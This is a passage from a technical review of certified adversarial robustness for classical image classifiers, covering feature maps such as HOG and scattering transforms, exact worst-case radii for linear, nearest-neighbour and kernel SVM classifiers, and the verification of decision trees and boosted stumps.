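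Bruna and Mallat (2012), in *Invariant Scattering Convolution Networks*, analyse a simpler scheme of this kind, which aligns each image on an anchor point such as the maximum of a filter's output. They prove that the resulting representation is unstable under small deformations for any choice of anchor point. Their proof concerns stretching and warping rather than changes to individual pixel values, so it doesn't establish whether SIFT is stable under pixel changes. It does suggest that selecting points is a poor basis for a stability proof.

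An arXiv search found no published certificate that runs from pixels through HOG to a label. The search did not separately cover certificates for SIFT, which would be harder to produce.

The closest results cover changes to features, but not to the data used to compute them. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) proves that a neural network's classification of an anomaly from a histogram is robust under stated conditions on the histogram. The guarantee doesn't extend to the data behind the histogram. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (2019) describes a verifier that takes a region of input vectors and returns either a label that the SVM gives to all of them or "don't know". If those vectors are HOG features, the proof covers changes to the features but not to the pixels.

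The missing step may be possible. An analyst could bound each block separately, using the small turning angles where edges are strong and the maximum of 1.41 where the patch is flat, and then pass the resulting region to an SVM verifier. It is unclear whether that region would be small enough for the verifier to certify any real photograph at 4/255.

### Features designed to be stable

The wavelet scattering transform is a fixed feature map that avoids these problems. A wavelet is a short wave pattern with a particular size and orientation. The transform works like this:

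1. Filter the image with wavelets of several sizes and orientations.
2. Take the absolute value of each result.
3. Average over a window, which gives the first-order features, A|x ⋆ ψ₁|. Here ψ₁ is a wavelet, ⋆ means filtering and A means averaging.
4. Averaging loses fine detail, so filter the absolute values from step 2 with wavelets again, take absolute values and average. This gives the second-order features, A||x ⋆ ψ₁| ⋆ ψ₂|.

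Most implementations stop there, because little of the image's energy remains. Bruna and Mallat note that the first-order features are equivalent to SIFT descriptors for suitable wavelets. Unlike SIFT and HOG, the transform does not select keypoints or divide by any quantity that depends on the image.

That makes the stability proof short. Bruna and Mallat scale the filters so that their combined response at any frequency is at most 1, which means that filtering can't increase the distance between two images. Taking absolute values can't increase it either, because | |a| − |b| | ≤ |a − b|. A chain of such steps has the same property, so

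‖S(x) − S(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖

where S(x) is the full list of scattering features. The transform is non-expansive, meaning that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A head that is safe within 0.6 of the features now gives a certified radius of 0.6 in pixels. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a constant of 1 also holds for scattering transforms built from other families of filters.

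This stability lowers accuracy unless the head is large. *Scattering Networks for Hybrid Representation Learning* (Oyallon, Zagoruyko and colleagues, 2018) reports 84.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for scattering features and a head with three hidden layers, compared with 96.0% for a network that learned its own features. With a linear head, which is the easiest to certify, scattering features reached 17.4% on ImageNet, compared with 78.3% for a 200-layer network. Putting a deep network on top of the scattering features raised accuracy to 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and 68.7% on ImageNet, but that network then has to be verified like any other.

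A non-expansive feature map doesn't make a classifier robust either. Oyallon and colleagues attacked their linear ImageNet classifier with a version of FGSM and made it label a tiger cat as a magnetic compass. They concluded that a Lipschitz constant of 1 was not enough when the head is linear. They show only one example, but *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (Su and Kempe, 2023) reports the same weakness across CIFAR-10. Its classifier, which feeds scattering features to a small convolutional network, scored 76.4% on clean images and 0.04% after 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

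Changing each pixel value by up to 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a Euclidean distance of 1.74, and the composition rule allows its features to move as far. The head must therefore keep the same prediction when the features move by up to that distance, which ordinary training does not ensure.

Adding random noise to the features greatly raised accuracy under PGD, to 24.0%, but lowered clean accuracy to 50.8%. The 24.0% was measured against an attack and is not a proven bound. A conventional network trained on adversarial examples did better in the same test, with 31.5% under PGD and 58.1% on clean images.

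The constant of 1 is also easy to lose by accident. Engineers often rescale features before training an SVM so that each varies by a similar amount. *Riesz feature representation* (2023) warns that this rescaling distorts non-expansiveness, as does batch normalisation, a similar step inside neural networks. If a feature has a standard deviation of 0.01, dividing by it magnifies changes in that feature a hundredfold, so a certificate has to include the rescaling step.

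Scattering features remain in use. *Bayesian Scattering* (Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2026) combines them with a simple probabilistic head and lists stability to additive noise among the properties a good feature map should have. The goal is to get sensible uncertainty estimates when test images differ from training images, not to certify predictions against an attacker.

### When two images get the same features

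Stability alone is not enough, because a feature map that sends every image to the same point has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and is useless. The features also have to keep images of different classes apart, even after the attacker has changed the images.

HOG has many collisions. For example, an image and its photographic negative have the same features, because reversing a gradient changes neither its strength nor its bin. This collision is usually harmless, since a pedestrian in a negative is still a pedestrian. Bruna and Mallat show a more worrying case, in which two very different images have the same first-order scattering features and only the second-order features separate them.

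Bhagoji and colleagues use collisions to show a limit on how well any head can perform. If an allowed change to an image u from one class and an allowed change to an image v from another can produce the same features, the head must give both altered images the same label, which is wrong for at least one of them.

To get a limit for a whole dataset, they draw a graph with a point for each image and a line between every such pair. If a head may answer at random, let q be the probability that it classifies an image correctly under the worst allowed change. Every line then imposes the condition

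q(u) + q(v) ≤ 1

and the best values that satisfy all these conditions give a lower bound on the robust error of any head. For example, if 1,000 test images contain 200 separate conflicting pairs, with no image in more than one pair, the robust error is at least 20%. Missing some of the lines only makes the bound weaker, so it remains valid even if the search for collisions is incomplete.

For a linear feature map there is an exact formula. The attacker's best plan is to give both images the features of their midpoint, and the Euclidean budget this needs is

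ε(u, v) = ½ ‖Vᵀ(v − u)‖

where Vᵀ keeps the part of the difference that the feature map can detect. Suppose two images differ by 0.6 in a direction that the map keeps and by 0.8 in a direction that it discards. They are 1.0 apart, so without a feature map each would have to move 0.5 before they met. With the feature map, 0.3 is enough. The discarded difference costs the attacker nothing.

For networks with ReLU layers, Bhagoji and colleagues search for collisions by solving a series of convex problems. A modified standard gradient attack was far less effective. They tested small networks on pairs of classes from MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). In fully connected networks, fixing just the first linear layer raised the lower bound on the loss, and fixing the first ReLU layer as well raised it considerably more. Narrower layers gave higher bounds. Linear convolutional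 layers, which produced more numbers than they took in, did not raise the bound. The bound was smaller for features from networks trained on adversarial examples than for features from ordinary networks.

The tests allowed large changes, with Euclidean lengths between 2 and 6. Changing every pixel of an MNIST digit by 4/255 has a length of only 0.44, and there may be few or no collisions at that size. The results also don't transfer directly to HOG, because the search relies on piecewise-linear layers. Still, they give a reason to worry about feature maps that compress heavily, as HOG does. In the baseline setting that Hsain and colleagues tested, HOG reduced 4,096 greyscale pixels to 384 numbers.

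Keeping more features can also leave a classifier open to attack. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, compare the features a classifier uses with those used by an oracle, such as a human observer, who supplies the correct labels. They call a classifier strong-robust if it almost always gives the same label to two inputs that the oracle finds nearly identical. They prove that a classifier that uses all of the oracle's features and at least one more is not strong-robust, however accurate it is. An attacker can change the extra feature until the label flips without the oracle noticing.

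The theorem assumes that distances in both feature spaces come from norms and that the classifier is continuous almost everywhere. It must also assume that the head actually uses the extra feature. A head that ignores it would be unaffected, and Wang, Gao and Qi point out that a classifier that always gives the same answer is strong-robust. The attacker is also unusually powerful, because it is limited only by what the oracle notices and can change a feature the oracle ignores by any amount. If each pixel can change by at most 4/255, an extra feature that barely responds to pixels might do no damage.

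Even so, the theorem describes a real weakness. The SVMs that Izmailov and colleagues attacked had given arbitrary weights to pixels at the edge of the digit images, which no human reader would look at. Wang, Gao and Qi conclude that a classifier can be both accurate and strong-robust only if its features match the oracle's. If it lacks some of them, it can't be accurate. HOG's handling of faint patterns in the sky suggests that human designers are not well placed to find the right features, because its block normalisation amplifies patterns that people ignore.

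### A robot with a simple head

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?*, Melis, Demontis and colleagues (2017) studied the vision system of the iCub, a humanoid robot that learns to recognise objects when a person shows and names them. Retraining a deep network on the robot would take too much computing power, so the robot uses a fixed, pre-trained network to turn each image into 4,096 features and retrains only a simple classifier on top. Nobody had analysed these features. Melis and colleagues tested a linear SVM and a kernel SVM as the classifier on up to 28 household objects.

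Both SVMs lost accuracy at a similar rate as the allowed change grew. The attack also worked when Melis and colleagues limited it to changing the label on a detergent bottle, as a sticker might.

To find out why, they changed training images by a Euclidean distance of 10 and measured how far the features moved. Random changes moved the features by 0.022 on average, and adversarial changes moved them by 2.386, over a hundred times as far. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the description of the attack suggests, a distance of 10 means that each value changes by less than a twentieth of a grey level on average.

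Experiments with random changes can badly underestimate a Lipschitz constant. For this network, they suggest a constant of about 0.002, but the adversarial changes prove that it is at least 0.24. An analyst who used the smaller number in the composition rule would claim a radius at least a hundred times too large.

Melis and colleagues also tried to repair the system by changing only the head. Their modified kernel SVM rejects an input when no class gets a positive score, which happens when the features are far from all the training examples. Rejection helped in most of their tests. A stricter threshold helped more but also made the robot reject more unaltered images.

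The defence works against what Melis and colleagues call blind-spot examples, which are adversarial examples whose features fall in a region with no training data. An attacker who is allowed to change the image more can move its features in among the training examples of another class. The head then cannot distinguish the altered image from a genuine member of that class, and Melis and colleagues conclude that the only remedy is to change the features.

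## Computing the exact worst case for linear and nearest-neighbour classifiers

Under the composition rule, a certified radius in pixels depends on r, the distance the features can move before the classifier head changes its label. For linear and nearest-neighbour heads, we can compute the largest valid r exactly. The same methods work on raw pixels when there is no feature map, which is how researchers have mostly tested them.

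### Linear classifiers

A two-class linear classifier gives an input x the score w · x + b. Adding a perturbation δ to x changes the score by w · δ. If the score is positive, the attacker wants w · δ to be as negative as possible.

With an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the best attack is FGSM, which lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. With an ℓ2 budget, the best attack moves straight against w and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. Mathematicians call the norm that multiplies ε the dual of the norm that limits the attacker, and write it ‖w‖*. The label holds as long as the score is larger than ε‖w‖*, so the certified radius is

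R = |w · x + b| / ‖w‖*

The top of the fraction is the margin.

A linear classifier with w = (3, 4) and b = −5 has a margin of 9 + 4 − 5 = 8 at the input (3, 1). The ℓ2 norm of w is 5, so the ℓ2 radius is 8/5 = 1.6. Moving that far against w takes an attacker to (2.04, −0.28), where the margin is zero. For an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm of w is 3 + 4 = 7, so the radius is 8/7, or about 1.14. Lowering both input values by 8/7 also brings the margin to zero. Neither radius could be larger, so the certificate is complete as well as sound. However, Jin and colleagues showed that rounding can make the computed radius slightly too large.

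The formula ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1. An attacker can't darken a black pixel, so the true radius may be larger. This is easy to correct for an ℓ∞ budget. SAVer, the verifier from *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines*, computes the lowest and highest allowed values of each pixel and picks whichever moves the score further toward the wrong class. If the resulting score has the wrong sign, those pixel values are an adversarial example.

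With more than two classes, the method depends on how the classifier combines its scores. If it computes one score per class and picks the highest, the analyst applies the formula to the difference between the winner's weights and each rival's. The smallest of the resulting radii is exact. Many SVM programs instead train a classifier for every pair of classes and let them vote. *Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* gives an example with five classes and an allowed region of only two images. Class 1 wins on both images with three votes. Class 5 gets two votes on each, but from different classifiers. A verifier that checks the classifiers one by one finds that four of them could vote for class 5, so it can't certify an image that is safe.

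An exact radius can still be tiny, especially in high dimension. If all n weights have the same absolute size, ‖w‖₁ is √n times ‖w‖₂, so the ℓ∞ radius is the ℓ2 radius divided by √n. An ℓ2 radius of 1 then corresponds to an ℓ∞ radius of 4.6 grey levels for a 32 by 32 colour image, and two thirds of a grey level at 224 by 224. The ℓ∞ radius shrinks when the weight is spread over many values that each carry little information about the label. Enlarging a picture by repeating its pixels doesn't shrink it, because the ℓ2 radius grows in proportion to √n.

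Goodfellow and colleagues, for example, attacked a logistic regression. The exact radius can be computed for every image it classifies correctly, but only about 1% of the images had a radius of at least 0.25.

### One optimisation problem per training image

The output of a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier jumps between labels and has no useful gradient, so earlier attacks used heuristics or smoothed copies of the classifier. One published claim was that the smallest adversarial perturbation always lies on the straight line from the test image z to a training image of another class.

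The shortest path across the boundary may not point towards a training point of another class, as a two-pixel example shows. Let z be (0, 0), with a training point of its own class at (10, 0) and one of another class at (10, 1). The boundary is the horizontal line halfway between the two training points, so z reaches it by moving up 0.5. An attacker who moves z straight towards (10, 1) has to travel 5.02 to reach the same line. In their study of nearest-neighbour classifiers, Wang and colleagues point out that the ratio between these two distances can be made arbitrarily large.

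They find the true minimum by taking each training point xⱼ of another class in turn and asking for the shortest δ that brings z at least as close to xⱼ as to every training point xᵢ of the correct class:

minimise ½‖δ‖² such that ‖z + δ − xⱼ‖² ≤ ‖z + δ − xᵢ‖² for every xᵢ of the correct class

The conditions look quadratic, but ‖z + δ‖² appears on both sides and cancels. What remains is linear in δ:

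δ · (xⱼ − xᵢ) + ½(‖z − xᵢ‖² − ‖z − xⱼ‖²) ≥ 0

Each condition requires z + δ to be on xⱼ's side of the plane halfway between xᵢ and xⱼ. Minimising a squared length under linear conditions is a convex quadratic programme, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. The shortest δ over all choices of xⱼ has length ε*.

The whole problem takes polynomial time because n training points give fewer than n programmes, each has fewer than n conditions, and known algorithms solve a convex quadratic programme in polynomial time. Each programme finds the closest point of the region in which one training point is the nearest, without listing the region's corners. Mapping out these regions in full would take time that grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

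### The dual problem and a quick bound

Every convex quadratic programme has a partner, its dual, whose solutions prove lower bounds. Write the linear conditions together as Aδ + b ≥ 0, where each row of A is a difference xⱼ − xᵢ. (This b is a list of constants, not the offset of a linear classifier.) The dual gives each condition a weight λᵢ that is zero or positive:

maximise −½ λᵀAAᵀλ − λᵀb

Any valid λ gives a lower bound on the minimum of ½‖δ‖², and the best λ gives exactly that minimum, with δ = Aᵀλ. An attacker therefore needs only one δ that satisfies the conditions for one xⱼ, while a verifier needs a valid λ for every xⱼ. The smallest of the resulting bounds is the certified radius.

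If only one λᵢ is allowed to be non-zero, the best choice has a formula, so the verifier has nothing to solve. Let D be the distance from z to xⱼ, d the distance from z to xᵢ, and s the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ. The distance from z to the halfway plane is then

(D² − d²) / (2s)

or zero if z is already on xⱼ's side. To make xⱼ the nearest neighbour, the attacker has to cross all of its halfway planes, so the perturbation must be at least as long as the distance to the farthest one. The quick bound takes that largest distance for each xⱼ and then the smallest result over all xⱼ.

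Suppose z is at the origin, with two training points of its own class at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and one of another class at (−3, 0). For both pairs D is 3, d is 1 and s is √10, so the quick bound is 8 / (2√10), or about 1.265. Moving z that far straight towards one of the planes takes it to (−1.2, −0.4), which is equally far from (−3, 0) and (0, 1). But (0, −1) is closer than either, so the label stays the same. The attacker has to reach both planes at once, and the nearest point where they meet is (−4/3, 0), at a distance of 1.333. In the dual, a weight of 0.4 on one condition gives 1.265, and weights of 2/9 on each give 1.333.

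### Tightness and running time

Solved naively, the programmes would take far too long. MNIST has 60,000 training digits, so each test image needs about 54,000 programmes, one for each training image of another digit. With only 6,000 training points, a commercial solver took 20 seconds for a single programme. Wang and colleagues make the computation practical like this:

1. Sort the training points of other classes by their distance from z, so that the likeliest ones come first.
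2. Before solving the programme for xⱼ, compare its quick bound with the shortest successful attack found so far. If the bound is larger, xⱼ cannot improve on that attack, so skip it.
3. Within a programme, drop every xᵢ that is so much farther from z than xⱼ is that no perturbation of the length in question could reach their halfway plane.
4. Solve what is left through the dual, starting with all weights at zero and changing one weight at a time. This is fast because few planes matter at the solution. In a sample of 100 MNIST programmes, about 50 of 7,600 weights were non-zero on average.

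After screening, an average of 2.5 programmes per image remained out of some 54,000. Without the sorting, 25.5 remained.

The table gives the average ℓ2 length for 100 correctly classified test images, and the total time on MNIST.

| Method | What it gives | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | Seconds (MNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick bound | Lower bound | 1.370 | 1.073 | 102 |
| All programmes, with screening | Exact value | 1.491 | 1.128 | 178 |
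| First programme only | Attack | 1.530 | 1.142 | 44 |
| Best earlier attack | Attack | 1.616 | 1.264 | 164 |

On MNIST, the quick bound was 8% too low and the best earlier attack was 8% too high, so both were fairly close to the exact value. The exact method took about as long as that attack. The exact MNIST value is more than three times the length of a change of 4/255 to every pixel.

The method also handles ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets, using linear programmes instead of quadratic ones. On MNIST the classifier had a lower certified robust error than a small network in the same study, but Wang and colleagues expect it to be inaccurate on harder datasets such as CIFAR-10, where pixel distance is a poor measure of how similar two images are in content.

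### Fewer stored points, and other distances

A nearest-prototype classifier works the same way but compares the image with a smaller set of learned examples instead of the training images, so the same programmes can verify it. The standard certificate used to be simpler. If the nearest prototype of the correct class is at distance d from the image and the nearest prototype of any other class is at distance D, the image is safe within (D − d)/2, because moving the image changes each distance by at most the amount it moves.

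In the worked example, this gives a radius of 1, while the quick bound gives 1.265. For a pair of points, the quick bound is the half-difference multiplied by (D + d)/s. This factor is at least 1 by the triangle inequality, and it is large when z is much farther from both prototypes than they are from each other.

*Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) compares these bounds for a classifier with 4,000 prototypes on MNIST. The average half-difference bound was 0.39. Using the halfway planes raised it to 1.86, and accounting for the legal pixel range raised it to 1.96. The exact value was 1.99 and took about half a second per image to compute. For another team's prototype classifier, the half-difference bound had certified 34.4% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. Voráček and Hein computed the exact share for the same classifier and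 got 67.1%, so the earlier bound had missed about half of the robust images.

They also found that the exact worst case for a nearest-neighbour classifier can be computed in polynomial time under an ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ budget if the classifier compares images by Euclidean distance. If it uses ℓ1 or ℓ∞ distance instead, the squared terms no longer cancel and the boundary between two prototypes is not a plane. Five of the six combinations of these two distances with the three budgets are NP-hard.

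A designer can also enlarge the radii by choosing which points to keep. In *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) delete the fewest training points needed to leave any two with different labels at least 2r apart. By the half-difference rule, a test image at distance t from a stored point of its own class is then safe within a radius of r − t. The guarantee covers only images closer than r to a stored point of their own class, and deleting points may reduce accuracy.

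Better features improve accuracy more than better prototypes, but the certificate then covers only changes measured in the features. Voráček and Hein built a prototype classifier on the internal features of AlexNet, using a distance designed to match human judgements of similarity. On CIFAR-10 it had 80.3% clean accuracy and 40.5% certified accuracy under that distance. Attacks on the pixels cut its accuracy to 23% at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, 2% at 4/255 and zero at 8/255.

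Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, try to close this gap by training the network not to magnify small changes, so that the composition rule would apply. They enforce this limit only for random noise around the training images, so, as they acknowledge, their results are empirical rather than certified. The iCub experiments showed that random changes can be much less harmful than those an attacker chooses.

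### Why voting widens the gap

Many nearest-neighbour classifiers take a vote among the K closest training points. Hsain and colleagues, for example, tested one with K = 3. Voting makes exact verification much harder. When K = 1, each training point has one region in which it decides the label, but when K = 3, every set of three training points can have its own region, and 60,000 training images form about 36 trillion sets of three. Yang and colleagues found this kind of exact search efficient only for K = 1.

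Wang and colleagues compute bounds instead of the exact worst case. For two classes and K = 3, the attacker has to move the input until two points of the wrong class are closer to it than all but one of the points of the correct class. The verifier takes the second-largest plane distance for each wrong-class point, and then the second-smallest of the results. This bound is sound, and computing it takes no longer for large K than for small K. But it treats each wrong-class point separately, ignoring that a single perturbation has to bring the input close enough to both.

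Adding a second wrong-class point at (3, 0) to the worked example shows how loose the bound can be. All four plane distances are 1.265, so the bound for K = 3 is still 1.265. But the wrong-class points are now on opposite sides of z, so moving towards one means moving away from the other. The smallest successful attack moves z straight up or down by 4, more than three times the bound, until one of the points of its own class is as far away as the two wrong-class points.

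Tests on MNIST zeros and eights show the same pattern. For K = 1, the average lower bound was 2.27 and the best attack 2.49, a gap of 10%. For K = 9, the lower bound was 2.18 and the best attack 3.79, a gap of over 70%. The attacks may have needed longer perturbations at K = 9 because voting makes the classifier harder to fool, or because the attack is worse at searching when K is large. The lower bound fell slightly, so it doesn't support the first explanation.

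### Kernel support vector machines

The score of a kernel SVM is a weighted sum of similarities to stored training points, the support vectors:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x) + b

Here yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of the support vector, αᵢ is a learned weight, and k measures similarity. The most common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(xᵢ, x) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as x moves away from xᵢ. Support vectors of one class therefore raise the score around them, and those of the other class lower it. To find the worst case, a verifier must find the lowest score within the norm ball. This problem is not convex, so a solver that only moves downhill may stop at a local minimum that is not the lowest point. Liu, Gu and Qin (2023), in *Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach*, describe the problem as NP-hard in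 general, though the proof they cite is for a different kernel, the sigmoid.

A kernel SVM is linear in an abstract feature space, which gives a simple certificate. For the RBF kernel, the map into that space has a Lipschitz constant of at most √(2γ), so the composition rule gives an ℓ2 radius of |f(x)| / (‖w‖√(2γ)), where w is the weight vector in that space. This radius is sound but usually too small, because most points in the feature space do not correspond to any image, so the attacker may be unable to move in the worst direction.

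SAVer bounds the score more directly. Its basic method replaces each pixel with the interval of values it may take and carries the intervals through the formula. The resulting bounds can be too wide, because interval arithmetic treats each appearance of a pixel as if it could vary independently. If x is between −1 and 1, for example, it gives x − x a range of −2 to 2, although the answer is always 0. A kernel SVM uses every pixel once per support vector, so the error adds up. In a toy example with four support vectors, intervals put the score between −9.2 and 12.7, a range that includes both signs and so cannot prove that the classification stays the same.

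SAVer therefore also runs a second method, which records how the score depends on each pixel and collects everything non-linear in one error term. In the toy example, this keeps the whole range above zero, which proves the input safe. Neither method always gives the tighter range, so SAVer takes the overlap of the two.

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* makes an arithmetic error in its example of this point. For the function (1 + 2x₁ − x₂)² − ¼(2 + x₁ + x₂)², with both variables between −1 and 1, it subtracts two error terms that should be added and gets a maximum of 14. The function equals 15 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. A certificate is reliable only if the program that issues it is correct, and a verifier that made this mistake would be unsound. The published arithmetic doesn't show whether SAVer's code makes it.

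SAVer certified every correctly classified image among the first 100 MNIST test images for an SVM with an RBF kernel at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, just under 8/255. For a polynomial kernel of degree 9, it certified 96.7%. The slower of its two methods took at most half a second per image. The certified share fell when the SVM had more training data, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Looser bounds could also explain the drop, because more training data usually means more support vectors, and their approximation errors add up.

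Liu and colleagues get tighter bounds by rewriting the SVM as a small network with one or two hidden layers and solving a dual problem. They attach a multiplier to each equation that links one layer to the next, and any choice of multipliers gives a valid lower bound on the score. They tested SVMs for four pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Their method certified the same share of images as SAVer for linear kernels, the same share or slightly more for polynomial kernels, and clearly more for RBF kernels. It can be slow, since the solver may take up to about ten million steps.

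The nearest-neighbour method is exact because it solves convex programmes, for which the best dual value equals the true worst case. For a kernel SVM, the two values can differ even with the best multipliers. If zero lies between them, the method cannot certify a safe image, however long the solver runs.

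## Verifying decision trees, and why ensembles are hard

A decision tree is one of the quickest classifiers to run. It applies a few yes-or-no tests to single features, such as whether x₁ is above 0.45, and the results lead to a leaf that holds the label. A single tree is also easy to verify. But verifying an ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many trees, is NP-complete, even though computing its predictions is still exact and almost instant.

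### A single tree

The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, because each question on the way restricts one feature to one side of a threshold. To find ε*, the verifier measures the distance from the input to every box with a different label and takes the smallest.

Suppose a tree outputs "car" if x₁ is above 0.45. Otherwise, it outputs "frog" if x₂ is above 0.6 and "car" if not. It labels the input (0.5, 0.4) "car". To reach the only "frog" leaf, an attacker has to lower x₁ by 0.05 and raise x₂ by 0.2. The exact radius is therefore 0.2 in the ℓ∞ norm and √(0.05² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.206 in the ℓ2 norm.

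Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, update the distance while walking down the tree, so the running time is linear in the number of nodes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees*, extend this result to every ℓp norm. This works because the nearest point of a box is easy to find by moving each feature that lies outside its interval to the nearer end.

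The region the attacker can reach can be any box, not just a norm ball, so an analyst could give the verifier a separate interval for each HOG feature, as for an SVM.

Single trees lack accuracy, as Hsain and colleagues' results on HOG features showed, so people combine many trees. A random forest trains its trees separately and takes a vote or averages their outputs. Boosting trains trees one after another, each to correct the errors of the ones before, and adds up their scores.

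### Why combining trees changes the problem

An ensemble of 100 trees of depth 4 needs at most 400 comparisons to make a prediction. Verifying it requires considering combinations of leaves rather than one leaf at a time, because the total depends on which leaf the input reaches in every tree. With 16 leaves per tree, there are 16¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰, combinations. No input can reach most of them, because their boxes don't overlap. The hard part is finding the worst combination that an allowed input can reach.

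Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that this is NP-complete by reducing 3-SAT, a known hard problem, to it. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "a or not b or c". They build one small tree per clause, with a feature value above 0.5 standing for "true". A tree outputs +1 if its clause holds, and minus the total number of clauses if it doesn't. With 13 clauses, the outputs sum to 13 if every clause holds, and to at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any clause fails. Deciding whether the sum can be positive therefore solves the 3-SAT problem.

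Each tree in this construction is only three questions deep. Fast prediction helps only to check a proposed attack, which takes a single run of the ensemble. It doesn't help to find an attack or to prove that none exists.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues point out that the ensembles people train in practice might be easier. Some special cases also have fast exact methods, and the most useful of these cases is the ensemble of stumps.

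### Stumps under an ℓ∞ budget

A stump is a tree with one question and two leaves. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to compute the exact worst case for T boosted stumps in O(T log T) time under an ℓ∞ budget. They note that boosted stumps worked well in practice in early object and face detectors.

Since each stump reads one feature, the verifier can group the stumps by feature and write the score as F(x) = F₁(x₁) + F₂(x₂) + … An ℓ∞ budget limits each feature separately, so changing one feature leaves the attacker just as free to change the others. The minimum of the sum is then the sum of the minimums:

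min F(x + δ) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε  =  Σₖ min Fₖ(xₖ + δₖ) over |δₖ| ≤ ε

Each Fₖ is piecewise constant and changes only at its stumps' thresholds. The verifier sorts the thresholds, checks the value of Fₖ on each piece the perturbation can reach, and takes the smallest. The log T in the running time comes from the sorting.

Take the input (0.5, 0.4), a budget of 0.1 and three stumps:

- +1 if x₁ is at least 0.45, otherwise −1
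- +0.8 if x₁ is at least 0.3, otherwise −0.8
- +0.5 if x₂ is at least 0.35, otherwise −0.5

The score is 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.3. The attacker can move x₁ anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, which can cross 0.45 but not 0.3, so the lowest total from x₁ is −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. The attacker can also lower x₂ to 0.3, which crosses 0.35 and gives −0.5. The worst score is −0.7, so the input is not safe. The attacker needs both crossings, and each takes a change of just over 0.05, so the exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.05.

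### Other norms

Under an ℓ2 budget the features are no longer independent, because changing one leaves less of the budget for the others. In the example, either crossing alone requires a change of 0.05, but the two together require √(0.05² + 0.05²), or about 0.071. With a budget of 0.06, the attacker can make only one. The lowest score is then 0.3, and the input is safe. A verifier that minimised each feature separately would still get −0.7 and fail to certify the input.

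With many features, the attacker faces a knapsack problem. Each crossing uses up part of the budget, equal to the squared distance to the threshold, and lowers the score by some amount. The attacker wants the set of crossings that lowers the score most without exceeding the budget. Wang and colleagues used this correspondence to prove that exact verification of stump ensembles is NP-complete for every ℓp norm with 0 < p < ∞, including ℓ1 and ℓ2.

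The problem is easy again for ℓ0, which counts how many features change and ignores how far. Every changed feature counts equally, so the attacker picks the ones with the largest gains. A guarantee for stumps therefore depends heavily on how the attack is measured.

For the hard norms, Wang and colleagues divide the budget into small units and go through the features in turn, recording the lowest score the attacker can reach for each amount of the budget used. They round in the attacker's favour, so the method is sound but can fail to certify some safe inputs.

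### A quick bound for deeper trees

Deeper trees each use several features, so the sum no longer splits by feature, even under an ℓ∞ budget. Andriushchenko and Hein split it by tree instead. They find the worst leaf value that the ball reaches in each tree and add these values up. The true worst case can't be lower than this sum, so a positive sum certifies that no perturbation in the ball changes the prediction. Computing the sum takes time proportional to the number of leaves.

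The bound can be loose because the worst cases of different trees may require incompatible changes to the input. Let x₁ be 0.5 and the budget 0.1. Tree A outputs +1 if x₁ is above 0.45 and −0.5 otherwise. Tree B outputs +1 if x₁ is below 0.55 and −0.5 otherwise. Each tree's own worst case is −0.5, so the bound is −1 and the verifier can't certify the input. But x₁ can't be below 0.45 and above 0.55 at once. At most one tree changes its output, so the true worst score is 0.5 and the input is safe. These two trees are stumps that split on x₁, so checking the total score across the allowed values of x₁ would reveal the conflict. In deeper trees a conflict can involve many features, and searching along just one is then not enough.

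Andriushchenko and Hein compared the bound with the exact robust error for boosted trees of depth 4. With ordinary training, the exact error on handwritten 2s and 6s was 89.6% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and the bound was 100%. On a diabetes dataset at a budget of 0.05, the exact error was 55.2% and the bound was 61.7%.

### Training against the bound

The bound becomes much tighter when the trees are trained to optimise it. Andriushchenko and Hein choose each new split and its two leaf values to minimise an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For a fixed threshold, choosing the leaf values is a convex problem. They then prune each finished tree so that adding it to the ensemble is sure to lower the bound. Worst-case training time grows as n² for n training examples, compared with n log n for XGBoost, a widely used boosting program.

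For the 2s and 6s, this cut the exact robust error from 89.6% to 3.8%, and the bound was 4.1%. Across all eight two-class tasks, the bound was at most half a percentage point above the exact value. The clean error usually rose, by 4.6 points in the worst case (diabetes) and from 0.4% to 0.7% for the digits. Training on adversarial examples from an attack worked less well, leaving a robust error of 15.1% on the digits. Andriushchenko and Hein argue that such training minimises only a lower bound on the loss, and see no reason to do that when a tight upper bound is available.

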